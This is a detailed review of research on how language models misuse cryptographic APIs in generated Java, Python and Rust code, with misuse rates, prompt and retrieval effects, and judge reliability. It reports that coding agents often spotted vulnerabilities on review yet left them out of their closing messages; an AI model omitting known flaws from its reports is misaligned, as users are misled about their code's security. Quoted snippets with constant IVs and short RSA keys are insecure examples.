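A bad default can't explain this line, because the model had to write extra characters to get the insecure mode. The paper doesn't report how many of the 86 programs specified ECB explicitly and how many got it by default. Those counts would help separate the influence of the training data from the API's.

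Asking for CBC mode removed this problem and added another. In 71 of 86 programs, the IV was predictable, often because it was a constant:

```java
byte[] raw = "0123456789abcdef".getBytes("UTF-8");
IvParameterSpec iv = new IvParameterSpec(raw);
```

Fixed or predictable keys were also much more common in the programs for CBC (90%) than in those for symmetric encryption (42%), although CBC doesn't require a fixed key. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 had learned a standard template for CBC code, with one constant for the key and another for the IV, and reproduced the whole template whenever the prompt mentioned CBC. One of the programs printed in the paper has this layout. The study can't confirm this explanation, but the interface and the need for a complete program are unlikely to account for the increase, since both were the same for the two groups of tasks.

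All 28 programs for the CBC decryption task used a fixed key and a predictable IV instead of an IV supplied with the message.

### Short RSA keys

The short keys are the most interesting of the ten misuses, because neither the prompt nor any need for brevity accounts for them:

```java
KeyPairGenerator generator = KeyPairGenerator.getInstance("RSA");
generator.initialize(512);
```

The group wanted RSA keys of at least 2048 bits, and most of the shorter keys had 1024 or 512. In current versions of Java, deleting the second line makes this program safer because Oracle's provider then creates a 3072-bit key. Older versions had a weaker default, though it was never 512 bits. Rahaman and colleagues found three places in Apache projects where the default was 1024 bits.

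GPT-4 therefore added a line that weakened the key. The line most likely comes from old code or tutorials, not necessarily on GitHub, written when people considered such keys adequate. Mousavi and colleagues offer much the same explanation. The tendency also varied by task, with short keys in 54% of the signature programs and 24% of the asymmetric encryption programs, although both make keys with the same class. A model that imitates the examples it has seen for each task could easily produce this difference.

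### Salts, seeds and old algorithms

Predictable salts were the usual problem when GPT-4 derived a key from a password, with 57 cases in 69 programs. Some of these salts were constants and others were not random enough.

GPT-4's code for generating random numbers had only three faults in 87 programs. In one, GPT-4 created a `SecureRandom` object and then seeded it with the current time. The harm depends on the provider, since some mix the time into randomness they have already collected, and others may use it as the only seed. The low fault rate may be partly due to the prompts, which specify that the number is for an IV, a salt or "cryptographic applications". The hashing tasks mention integrity, but many of the others don't indicate what could go wrong.

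GPT-4 used a broken hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1 in 13 programs, and in five it built a MAC from such a function. Labelling these MACs as misuse is strict, because the known collisions in the hash functions are not enough to forge one, but five programs hardly affect the total.

GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that used MD5 and recommended SHA-256 in the explanation below it. The group scored only the code, since many developers copy it without reading further. For those answers, at least, a shortage of secure examples in the training data is an unlikely cause, because the model had learned that SHA-256 was a better option.

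### Why 62% and 64% are so close

Mousavi and colleagues write that GPT-4's JCA misuse rate "closely reflects" the state of open-source Java projects, which "implies a potential correlation" between the two. Elsewhere they caution that the reasons for the differences between interfaces remain uncertain. But the comparison with open-source projects is the study's main argument that GPT-4 repeats what is on GitHub, and it has several problems.

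The 62% is a share of whole programs, each of which usually uses JCA classes several times. Hazhirpasand and colleagues instead counted individual uses on GitHub, and classed 5,897 of 9,160 (64%) as misuses. If every CBC program by GPT-4 used one key, one IV and one cipher, the 86 programs would have 258 uses, including 148 misuses, and the misuse rate would be 57% by use but 91% by program. The GitHub survey also reports a rate of 72% for whole projects, so how closely the 62% matches the survey depends on which rate is used.

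The 59.7% that Tony and colleagues found for single-task call sequences is measured in a unit closer to the GPT-4 study's, but it includes faults, such as a missing text encoding, that the GPT-4 study did not count.

The mix of tasks also differs from GitHub's. GPT-4 received three tasks for every function, so hashing makes up 12% of its JCA programs, while Java's hashing class accounts for 31% of the uses on GitHub. GPT-4's misuse rate would have been about 52% if hashing had made up 31% of its programs and nothing else had changed. Mousavi and colleagues also included CBC as a separate function to study constant IVs. Without the CBC programs, the rate would have been 58%.

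With only nine functions, a match could easily occur by chance. The 732 programs carry much less information than 732 different tasks would, because thirty answers to one prompt tend to repeat the same choices. If the nine functions are treated as a random sample of everything people do with the JCA, the standard error of their average misuse rate is about 13 percentage points, much larger than the two-point gap.

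The two groups also used different detectors. The GitHub survey relied on the checker that uses CrySL rules, which are stricter than CryptoGuard's in several ways. Rahaman and colleagues found that it reports an error whenever a password has passed through a Java string or a symmetric key does not come from a key generator. In their basic tests, it failed to recognise four of nine correct uses. They were promoting a competing tool, but CrySL's own developers describe a similar case. In *CrySL* (2017), the checker reports a hashing program that can skip the call that supplies the data, although the paper calls this usage "not strictly insecure".

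The GitHub survey's misuse rate of 64% would probably have been lower under CryptoGuard's rules, and the 62% that Mousavi and colleagues found for GPT-4 would probably have been higher under CrySL's. Using the same rules for both might therefore have made GPT-4 look worse than the developers on GitHub.

A real link should also show up in the details, with GPT-4 doing badly where developers do badly. The GitHub survey gives enough figures for a rough check:

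| Java class | Correct uses on GitHub | GPT-4's programs without a misuse |
|---|---|---|
| `SecureRandom` | almost all | 97% (random numbers) |
| `Mac` | at least 87% | 5% (message authentication codes) |
| `SecretKeyFactory` | at least 87% | 14% (deriving a key from a password) |
| `Signature` | at most 6.58% | 45% (digital signatures) |
| `Cipher` | at most 6.58% | 0% (symmetric), 9% (CBC), 76% (asymmetric) |

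The figures agree for random numbers and for most of the encryption, but otherwise they are nearly reversed. Part of this difference comes from how faults are counted. When GPT-4 creates a MAC with a fixed key, the whole program counts as a failure, whereas the GitHub survey can count that fault against `SecretKeySpec`, the class that holds the key. At most 6.58% of the uses of that class were correct. If both groups had counted the same way, some of the disagreement would disappear, and some of the agreement might too. As they stand, the figures don't show the correlation that the two totals seemed to suggest.

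Even a perfect match might only mean that the interface misleads people and models in similar ways. Like a developer, a model has to settle many details that the request leaves open. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, which later tested newer models on 36 of the tasks, attributes the remaining misuse to this difficulty and notes that developers share it.

Mousavi and colleagues also mention interface design as a cause. They describe a loop in which confusing interfaces lead developers to write insecure code, which models then learn from. Both causes could contribute to the same line of code. Java allows `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, so thousands of developers wrote it, and GPT-4 might write it because they did.

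### Missing calls and other gaps

All ten JCA misuses in the study are parametric. The list includes no call-sequence misuses, such as a missing call to `doFinal` or `clearPassword`, although Tony and colleagues found both in human-written code.

GPT-4 may have made few such mistakes, since the ten types are only those that the group found. But CryptoGuard was unlikely to reveal them, because none of its 16 rules covers the order of calls, an unfinished operation or an uncleared password. The tool mostly starts from a value, such as the key in a call to `SecretKeySpec`, and traces it back through the program to check whether it comes from a constant. This method can't detect a missing call, because there is no value to trace.

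Two of the rules do detect certain missing calls, though neither checks call order in general. One checks whether a program that opens an encrypted connection then verifies the server's name. The other checks whether a program that creates an RSA key sets the key's length, because the default may be too short.

CogniCrypt, the tool built on CrySL, does have such a check. It uses typestate analysis, which follows each object through the program and compares the calls with the permitted order. *Integration of the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format in CogniCrypt* (2019) lists one type of error for a call that should not happen at that point and another for a missing call. *Supporting Error Chains in Static Analysis for Precise Evaluation Results* (2024) explains that one path through the program that breaks the order is enough to trigger a report. Mousavi and colleagues published all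 of GPT-4's programs, so anyone could run this check on them.

The results for encrypted connections give some reason to look for missing steps elsewhere. For those connections, the researchers checked whether the programs verified the server's name, and none of GPT-4's 76 programs did. The programs work without that step, just as they work without clearing a password, so it would be surprising if all 69 programs that derive a key from a password had called `clearPassword`. A missing `doFinal` is probably rarer, because encryption visibly fails without it.

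The minimum number of iterations for deriving a key is another weak point in the list. The group counted fewer than 1,000 as a misuse, as CryptoGuard does. That limit comes from RFC 8018, a 2017 specification for password-based cryptography that recommends at least 1,000. Egele and colleagues were already using the same limit by 2013, in the tool they ran on Android apps. Wickert and colleagues set the minimum ten times higher.

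Only three of the 69 programs used fewer than 1,000 iterations. A higher limit could have caught far more, but 59 of the 69 already had another misuse or fell below the limit, so even if the other ten had failed, the JCA misuse rate would have risen only from 62.0% to 63.4%. The limit matters more for a newer model that uses random salts and doesn't hard-code passwords. More of its programs would have no other misuse, so the choice between 1,000 and 10,000 iterations could decide whether they count as secure.

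The list also mentions predictable IVs only for CBC, so a program that reuses a nonce with GCM does not match the description, although this can be worse than repeating an IV in CBC. This gap barely affected GPT-4's score, because GPT-4 used ECB for nearly all of its symmetric encryption unless the prompt asked for CBC. It matters more for models that choose GCM themselves. For asymmetric encryption, the only listed misuse is a short key, so a program with a long key and poor padding passes.

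## GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 on the same Java tasks

In 2023, 65.9% of the usable programs that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for 36 Java security tasks contained at least one misuse. For an April 2026 version of the company's GPT-5.5, the figure on the same tasks was 36.6%. Tianhe Lu and colleagues at the University of Auckland ran the newer test for *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), reusing the tasks and misuse list that Mousavi and colleagues had created for GPT-4. They also tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and tried to lower both models' misuse rates by adding text to the prompt. One kind of text eliminated GPT-5.5's detected misuses, but it described the same misuses that the test was designed to detect.

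### The tasks and the three measures

Lu and colleagues kept the nine JCA functions and three JSSE functions from the GPT-4 study. Each function has three task wordings, making 36 in all. Each model generated 30 programs per wording under each of 11 conditions, for a total of 2 × 11 × 36 × 30 = 23,760 programs.

In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the task and a fixed instruction about format, which did not mention security. The instruction was to write a complete program in a single class that would compile with version 8 of the Java Development Kit and include a main function to test it.

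A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the API the task called for. The group added missing imports and exception handling but did not change algorithms, parameters or program logic. Lu read every valid program before seeing CryptoGuard's findings, then re-examined each case where the two disagreed, so the results depend on one person's judgement.

If a model makes N attempts, V of them are valid, and M of the valid programs contain a detected misuse, then

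- validity = V / N
- misuse rate among valid programs = M / V
- share of attempts that are valid and free of detected misuse = (V − M) / N

The misuse rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model misuses the API in every certificate check it writes, and a newer version fails to produce any that compile. The misuse rate falls because the bad programs are no longer counted, but the model is no more useful. The share of attempts that are valid and free of detected misuse stays the same.

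### Results without added text

The GPT-4 column below adds up the counts that Mousavi and colleagues published for the same 12 functions.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid programs, out of 1,080 attempts | 880 (81.5%) | 973 (90.1%) | 1,019 (94.4%) |
| Valid programs with a detected misuse | 580 (65.9%) | 569 (58.5%) | 373 (36.6%) |
| Attempts that were valid and free of detected misuse | 300 (27.8%) | 404 (37.4%) | 646 (59.8%) |

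Misuse rates differed widely between functions, which the overall rates don't show. GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse in asymmetric encryption, digital signatures or random numbers, which accounted for about 270 of its valid programs. Excluding these, its misuse rate on the other nine functions was about 50%, compared with 82% for GPT-4.

GPT-5.5 still did badly at deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening encrypted connections (SSL sockets). But even if all 270 programs for those functions had contained a misuse, the other six functions would still account for 103 faulty programs, more than a fifth of the valid programs it wrote for them.

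Its invalid programs were even more concentrated, with 60 of the 61 written for checking a server's name or certificate. For the other ten functions, 899 of 900 attempts were valid.

Llama's results were more extreme. It had no detected misuse in asymmetric encryption or signatures, but had a misuse in every valid program for six other functions: symmetric encryption, message authentication codes, key derivation, SSL sockets, hostname checks and certificate checks.

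The sampling settings may explain part of this pattern. Lu and colleagues ran Llama at a temperature of 0.4 and a top-p of 0.8. A temperature of 0.4 makes likely tokens even more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/0.4 = 2.5 and rescaling. Top-p then keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover 80% of the total probability. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to an insecure option and 30% to a secure one. If temperature is applied first, as is usual, it changes the split to about 89% and 11%, and top-p then removes the secure option, so the model would produce the insecure one every time.

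A 100% misuse rate does not mean that Llama had learned only the insecure form. OpenAI did not let users change the sampling settings for GPT-5.5, so sampling may also explain part of the gap between the two models.

### How much has changed since GPT-4

Misuse was 29 percentage points less common in GPT-5.5's programs than in GPT-4's, and the share of attempts that were valid and free of detected misuse more than doubled. This is a much better comparison than the one between GPT-4 and GitHub, because the researchers gave both models the same tasks and used the same misuse list and tool.

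It still has some weaknesses:

- The prompts were not identical. The request for a main function to test the program may encourage made-up passwords, in which case the comparison understates GPT-5.5's progress.
- Different people reviewed the programs, and they may have drawn the line differently for a "predictable" key or salt.
- Mousavi and colleagues published their tasks and GPT-4's programs, so GPT-5.5 may have seen both in training. This could have helped it or taught it more bad examples.
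- Part of the gain in validity may come from the added imports. Missing imports were a common reason why GPT-4's programs did not compile.

None of these seems large enough to explain a drop of 29 points. The uneven number of valid programs doesn't explain it either, since weighting every function equally would raise GPT-4's rate slightly, to 69%.

The seven-point difference between GPT-4 and Llama is much less convincing, because Llama's sampling settings alone could have changed its rate by that much.

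The change in RSA keys matters most for the question of training data. GPT-4 used short keys in 65 of its 168 programs for asymmetric encryption and signatures. Short keys are the only fault listed for these functions, so both newer models used adequate lengths. Old examples with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys are presumably still on GitHub. Newer code may now outnumber them in the training data, or later training may have made the models less likely to generate short keys. Either way, a model can evidently stop producing an insecure line that remains common in public code.

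### Adding reference text to the prompt

Retrieval means searching a collection of texts for passages related to a request and adding them to the prompt. Coding assistants often use it to supply documentation for unfamiliar libraries. Both models are already familiar with the JCA, so Lu and colleagues were testing whether the added text could correct insecure use of it.

Their collection had 2,954 passages: 1,269 from API documentation, 1,645 from official developer guides, seven from the security organisation OWASP, 20 complete code examples and 13 descriptions of misuses. They screened the code examples with CryptoGuard and by hand. For each task, the search program added the five passages that matched best to the prompt.

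The researchers compared two search methods, BM25 and dense retrieval. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the request, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's. The researchers tried embeddings from Jina AI, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI.

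For comparison, they also tried a set of passages that Lu chose by hand and a general security instruction without any passages. The table shows how the misuse rate changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Added to the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Security instruction only | −5.2 | −18.9 |
| Passages found by BM25 | −7.9 | −23.4 |
| Passages found with Jina embeddings | −32.7 | −31.0 |
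| Passages found with Qwen embeddings | −30.7 | −22.4 |
| Passages found with OpenAI embeddings | −29.0 | −29.2 |
| Passages chosen by hand | −37.0 | −27.5 |

The security instruction was to write secure, modern code and avoid insecure or outdated algorithms and modes. It roughly halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate but had little effect on Llama's. It did not mention passwords, salts or server names, so a model could follow it closely and still hard-code a password.

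All three kinds of dense retrieval worked well for both models. With Jina embeddings, only 5.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs had a detected misuse. BM25 may have helped Llama less because it often found the wrong passages. For half of the tasks, it retrieved at least one passage that Lu considered relevant, whereas dense retrieval did so for 86% to 92%.

Complete examples seem to have been especially useful. They made up less than 1% of the collection but 62% of the passages found with Qwen embeddings. When the group restricted that search to one type of source at a time, the misuse rates were:

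| Source of the passages | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| API documentation | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Official guides for developers | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Code examples | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Descriptions of misuses | 29.5% | 0.0% |

API documentation helped least, though it still lowered both models' misuse rates by about 13 points from the baseline. The official guides lowered Llama's misuse rate further but also reduced the share of its programs that were valid from 90.1% to 79.9%. Code examples did not reduce that share.

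The ranking of the sources is uncertain. Lu and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 12 functions at random, allowing repeats, and then three wordings for each, keeping the 30 programs for a wording together. Only one source, the misuse descriptions, had a clear effect on misuse when searched alone rather than with the whole collection, and only for GPT-5.5.

### A list of mistakes to avoid

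Shown descriptions of misuses, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,016 valid programs with no detected misuse. Its validity, 94.1%, was almost the same as at baseline.

Each description explained a misuse, its consequences and how to avoid it. Lu and colleagues took the 13 descriptions from the GPT-4 study and checked the finished programs for the same 13 misuses, so GPT-5.5 had been given the list of misuses it was tested on. The result shows that it can follow explicit rules about cryptographic code. It is unknown whether it would also avoid mistakes missing from the list, such as a reused GCM nonce or a forgotten call to `clearPassword`.

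Llama 3.3 had more trouble following the rules and still misused a cryptographic API in 29.5% of its valid programs. It did better when it had secure code to imitate. GPT-5.5 may be better at changing its code in response to a warning, but the uncertainty is too large to establish a difference between the models.

A developer who knows which mistakes to prevent could add such a list to the prompt with little effort, and it would probably be worthwhile. GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell from 36.6% to zero when the prompt changed, with no change to the model or its training data. The baseline rate was therefore not due to an inability to write secure versions of these functions.

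### Later models and the choice of algorithm

No published test of the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 seems to report cryptographic misuse separately. The closest recurring measurements come from Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models complete 80 functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. Twenty of these, five in each language, test whether the model chooses an insecure cryptographic algorithm.

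GPT-5.5 led the summer round with a pass rate of 68% across all tasks, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In August 2026, Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reported 70% for GPT-5.5's successor. The successor did much better in Python but not in Java. Its 15-point gain in Python amounts to three more tasks passed, if each of the 20 tasks per language ran once.

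SecurityBrief Asia reported that in an earlier round, models passed more than 85% of the cryptographic tasks but only 12% or 13% of those for two other weaknesses, log injection and cross-site scripting. The low Java average of 30% in the summer round doesn't imply poor cryptography, because a model that passed 90% of the cryptographic tasks and 10% of those for each of the other three weaknesses would also average 30%.

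Veracode's 85% pass rate and GPT-5.5's 36.6% misuse rate come from tests that cover different mistakes. Veracode's cryptographic tasks test the choice of algorithm, and AES in GCM mode is a good choice even if the program's key is in the source code. GPT-4 also did relatively well at hashing, where a broken algorithm is the only listed misuse. Models now seem to choose algorithms fairly well, but have more trouble with passwords and with checks that a program can run without.

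### Reasoning, tools and coding agents

Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off and gave it one attempt at each program. The model could not compile or run the code, search for documentation, or correct the code afterwards. Many programmers now use coding agents, which can do all of these things, so the 36.6% figure describes first drafts written without reasoning.

Compiler errors would probably help with validity more than with security, because a compiler reports a missing import but not a constant password. Reasoning could help more with security, because it lets the model work out where the password should come from.

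Tests of agents on other security weaknesses suggest that neither reasoning nor tools would be enough to prevent insecure cryptographic API usage. When Endor Labs, a software security company, tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent, the model scored 20.1% on security, 41 points below its score for working code.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, ran six agents at their highest reasoning settings on 450 tasks, with up to 500 turns each. The agents had to rewrite code that had once contained a real vulnerability, and the instructions didn't mention security. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code in 25.1% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24.7%. For a given model and task size, secure solutions generally took about as many turns as working but insecure ones.

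These percentages are not comparable with the Java results because Wu and colleagues chose hard cases and none of their eight groups of weaknesses is cryptographic. But a security reminder again helped one model more than the other. One added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions by 21.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 1.1, while on the Java tasks the general instruction helped GPT-5.5 more than Llama.

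The failed attempts are more relevant to whether models repeat public code. Security experts examined 20 failures by each agent. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often rewrote the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did this more literally than any other model. The agents had no network access, and Wu and colleagues had removed the original code and its history from the projects, so training data is the likely source. But this judgement rests on expert reading, and the paper doesn't count how many failures were copies.

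### Agents that copy the code around them

An agent can also copy insecure code from the project it is working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by changing the existing code while keeping the task the same.

Sun and colleagues built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agent had to fill in a missing piece of code, and the two versions of each task differed in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. Averaged over five agents, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The five agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Sun and colleagues tested them only on these memory-safety tasks.

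In a second set of tasks, closer to cryptography, three agents wrote web applications in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, in a folder that already held other applications. The new application did not depend on the existing ones, and the effect was smaller. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

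Poor protection of credentials was among the three weaknesses that spread most when the prompt asked agents to follow the existing style. The tests for it check, among other things, whether an application stores passwords as plain text or with a weak hash. This is the best available evidence that agents pick up insecure password handling from surrounding code, though it combines cryptographic mistakes with other kinds.

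Retrieval probably also works partly because models copy surrounding code. Secure examples in the prompt made Llama's Java programs safer, and secure code in a project made the agents' additions safer. An agent that adds encryption to a project full of `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` may well write the same line, even if it was trained to prefer GCM. No study seems to have tested this in Java.

A general request for secure code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. With that request, GPT-5.6 Sol's C and C++ solutions were all secure when the similar code was secure, but only 68% were secure when that code was insecure.

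The agents often recognised the flaw when asked to review their own code. GPT-6 Astra identified the target bug in 75.8% of the vulnerable solutions it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 64.2%. But GPT-6 Astra had not mentioned the bug in any of its closing messages, and Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned it in about one in eight. Asking an agent to review its own code therefore seems worthwhile, but it is still unknown how often the agent would catch a fixed IV or an unchecked server name.

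## Python and Rust code when the prompt asks for security

A general request for secure code roughly halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate on the Java tasks. In Python, more detailed requests had much less effect on seven other models. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave these models 150 cryptographic tasks, each in three wordings. With no security advice in the prompt, 74.2% of the programs contained at least one detected flaw, compared with 71.7% when the prompt required good practice and forbade known mistakes.

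### One task in three wordings

The insecure wording includes the kind of bad advice developers really give, such as turning off certificate validation for compatibility. The neutral wording asks for production-ready code without giving security instructions. The secure wording sets explicit requirements, such as a new random nonce for every message. The rest of the task stays the same, so differences in the results should come from the advice.

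Each model generated five programs for every prompt, or 2,250 programs per model and 15,750 in total. The table shows the share of programs with at least one detected flaw.

| Model | Insecure | Neutral | Secure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
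| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| All models | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 74.3% |

Bad advice made less difference than one might expect, and three of the models did slightly or clearly better with it than with no advice. Of the four larger models, only GPT-5.1 had results in the expected order. The published standard errors, about one percentage point per model, are too small because they treat the five answers to a prompt as independent. The 2.5-point gap between the neutral and secure wordings may therefore be partly chance.

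### Fixing one flaw and leaving the others

Every task has a target flaw, which the secure wording tries to prevent. Manolov and colleagues report that it often succeeded, but that the programs still had other weaknesses the prompt hadn't mentioned. Suppose the target is a fixed IV. A model could respond with this:

```python
iv = os.urandom(16)
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
ciphertext = iv + cipher.encrypt(pad(message, 16))
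```

The IV is now random, as requested. But CBC has no authentication tag, so an attacker can alter the ciphertext without the receiver noticing, and the program still counts as flawed.

The misuse rate is bad at registering this kind of improvement. If the target flaw occurs in a share t of programs and at least one other flaw occurs in a share o, independently, the share with any flaw is

1 − (1 − t)(1 − o)

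With t = 30% and o = 70%, that is 79%. Removing the target flaw from every program lowers it only to 70%.

Manolov and colleagues tentatively suggest that models satisfy the particular requirements in a prompt without checking the security of the whole program. GPT-5.5's Java result fits this idea, since its detected misuses disappeared when the prompt described all the misuses in the test. The average number of flaws under each wording would test the idea better, but the paper gives only one average for all three wordings combined.

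Security prompts can also make findings less severe while barely changing the share of programs flagged. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 424 Python tasks that invited many kinds of weakness. Telling it to write secure code and to expect malicious users lowered the share of flagged programs only from 76.3% to 72.0%, but high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of all findings. Weak random numbers, the category closest to cryptography, stayed at 1.3% of findings.

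Security advice worked better in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), which reports that it reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. The advice helped least when the task itself required something insecure. Urmi and colleagues found that, in a sample of 15 tasks, GPT-4o replaced or removed an explicitly requested unsafe construct three times without security advice and nine or ten times with it. A developer who needs MD5 to read an old file format might therefore get a safer program that can't read the file.

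### Counting what a program leaves out

CIPHER lists 58 types of flaw. Some may not be misuses, such as hardcoding the signature algorithm, which makes it harder to replace later. That type hardly affects the results, because it accounts for only 22 findings across all the models.

The rule about omissions matters far more. A program that omits a step needed for security counts as flawed unless the prompt assigned that step to another part of the system. A function that encrypts in CBC mode without a message authentication code therefore counts as flawed, even if the developer intends to add one in the calling function.

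"No authentication" is the most common of the flaws the paper lists for every model, with 4,332 findings. That is roughly a quarter of all findings, since the averages per program imply a total of about 17,000. If each program received the label at most once, it applies to 27.5% of the programs. Some of those programs had other flaws too, so the overall rate without this type would be between 47% and the reported 74%.

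Encryption without authentication is a real weakness, and it makes sense to count it when someone has asked for production-ready code, but the Java tests didn't count it as a misuse. The difference between GPT-5.1's 70% in Python and GPT-5.5's 36.6% in Java is therefore not a measure of how much OpenAI's models improved between versions, or evidence that Python is the more dangerous language.

*Broken by Default* used a narrower definition and found a lower rate. Its analyser flagged an average of 25% of the programs that seven models wrote for 100 cryptographic prompts, which covered key generation, random numbers and the choice of cipher. It also found that security instructions brought modest gains in this category but almost none in memory management.

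### Worse code or more code

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate and Qwen2.5 Coder, a much smaller model, the lowest. Their findings differ in a revealing way:

| Type of flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 627 | 615 |
| Hard-coded key | 266 | 88 |
| Key stored unprotected | 247 | 60 |
| Weak key derivation | 229 | 37 |
| Predictable salt or nonce | 172 | 26 |
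| MD5 or SHA-1 | 20 | 45 |
| Weak random numbers | 8 | 21 |

Qwen made more of the elementary mistakes, while the mistakes Claude made more often were mostly in obtaining and storing keys. A short function that receives its key as an argument can't derive the key badly or save it unprotected, but a complete program has to handle these steps itself. The figures are consistent with Claude having written longer programs with more features, each of which could contain a flaw.

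They are also what one would expect if Claude were simply worse at handling keys. The paper doesn't report how long the programs were or how many worked. An unfinished program with nothing to flag counts as secure, which could favour a weaker model. Comparing only programs that derive a key, or dividing the number of flaws by the number of cryptographic calls, would help distinguish between the explanations.

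Model size doesn't reliably predict these rates. Both GPT-5.1 models had lower rates than two of the three 7-billion-parameter models. CodeLlama, the oldest design in the group, accounted for 237 of the 312 findings of weak random numbers, so that mistake seems to be disappearing.

Nonce reuse was more common among the larger models. GPT-5.1 had 80 findings, Claude 67 and Gemini 39, compared with 5 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek Coder, possibly because the larger models chose GCM, which requires a nonce, more often. There were 255 findings in all, fewer than two per hundred programs. Some programs with a constant nonce may have been counted under "static IV" instead.

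### GPT-4o as judge

Manolov and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the flaws because 15,750 programs were too many to read by hand. They gave it each program with numbered lines and a list of permitted labels, and required it to quote the code that supported each finding. They ran it on each program several times and took the majority vote.

GPT-4o was instructed to report only flaws for which it could quote evidence, but also to flag missing authentication, for which there may be no line to quote.

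The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels for 210 programs by hand and measured an accuracy of 85.65%. About one in eight of its positive labels was wrong, and it missed about one in seven of the real flaws. If these error rates applied to whole programs, the false positives and missed flaws would nearly cancel in the overall rate. But the researchers probably counted something smaller than programs, such as individual labels, because no whole number out of 210 gives 85.65%.

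The paper describes the 210 audited programs as 9.33% of those judged, but they make up only 1.3%. The 9.33% figure is 210 divided by the number of programs from a single model. Even if the sample was spread evenly, it included just 30 programs per model, too few to support the paper's argument that judging errors barely affect comparisons between models. The paper acknowledges, for example, that GPT-4o might overlook more problems in code written by other OpenAI models.

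*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that language models are more likely to overrate code from other models than code from people. The study assessed correctness, not security, but a similar bias in security judgments would skew comparisons between models and people by making generated cryptographic code look more secure than it is.

Human experts also disagree about which programs are secure. For *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two experts independently labelled 50 generated Python programs as secure or not, and they agreed on 33 (66%). One considered 30 programs secure and the other only 17, so most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. The labels from the language model used as a judge matched one expert's on 74% of the programs and the other's on 72%, more often than the experts' labels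 matched each other.

Agreement is much higher on a narrower question. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge only had to decide whether a finding matched a known vulnerability. Two annotators agreed on all 50 sampled findings, and the judge agreed with them on 48. Deciding whether a program uses a constant IV is closer to that task than deciding whether it needs authentication, so GPT-4o's counts of constant IVs are probably more reliable than its counts of missing authentication.

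### Rust programs that do not compile

Some encryption libraries build in authentication. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked LLMs for Rust code that encrypts with two of them, `aes-gcm` and `chacha20poly1305`. The second combines the ChaCha20 cipher with Poly1305, which computes the authentication tag. A programmer who uses either library in the normal way can't select ECB or forget the tag.

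GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder each wrote ten programs per library under four prompts, 240 in all. Only 56 (23.3%) compiled.

| Prompt | Added to the basic request | Compiled | Compiled, without DeepSeek Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 21 of 60 | 11 of 40 |
| Constraint-based | The code must be secure, handle errors and compile | 14 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| Chain-of-thought | Three questions about the cipher, keys and nonces, to answer first | 4 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
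| Security-focused | Mistakes to avoid, with the correct calls | 17 of 60 | 17 of 40 |

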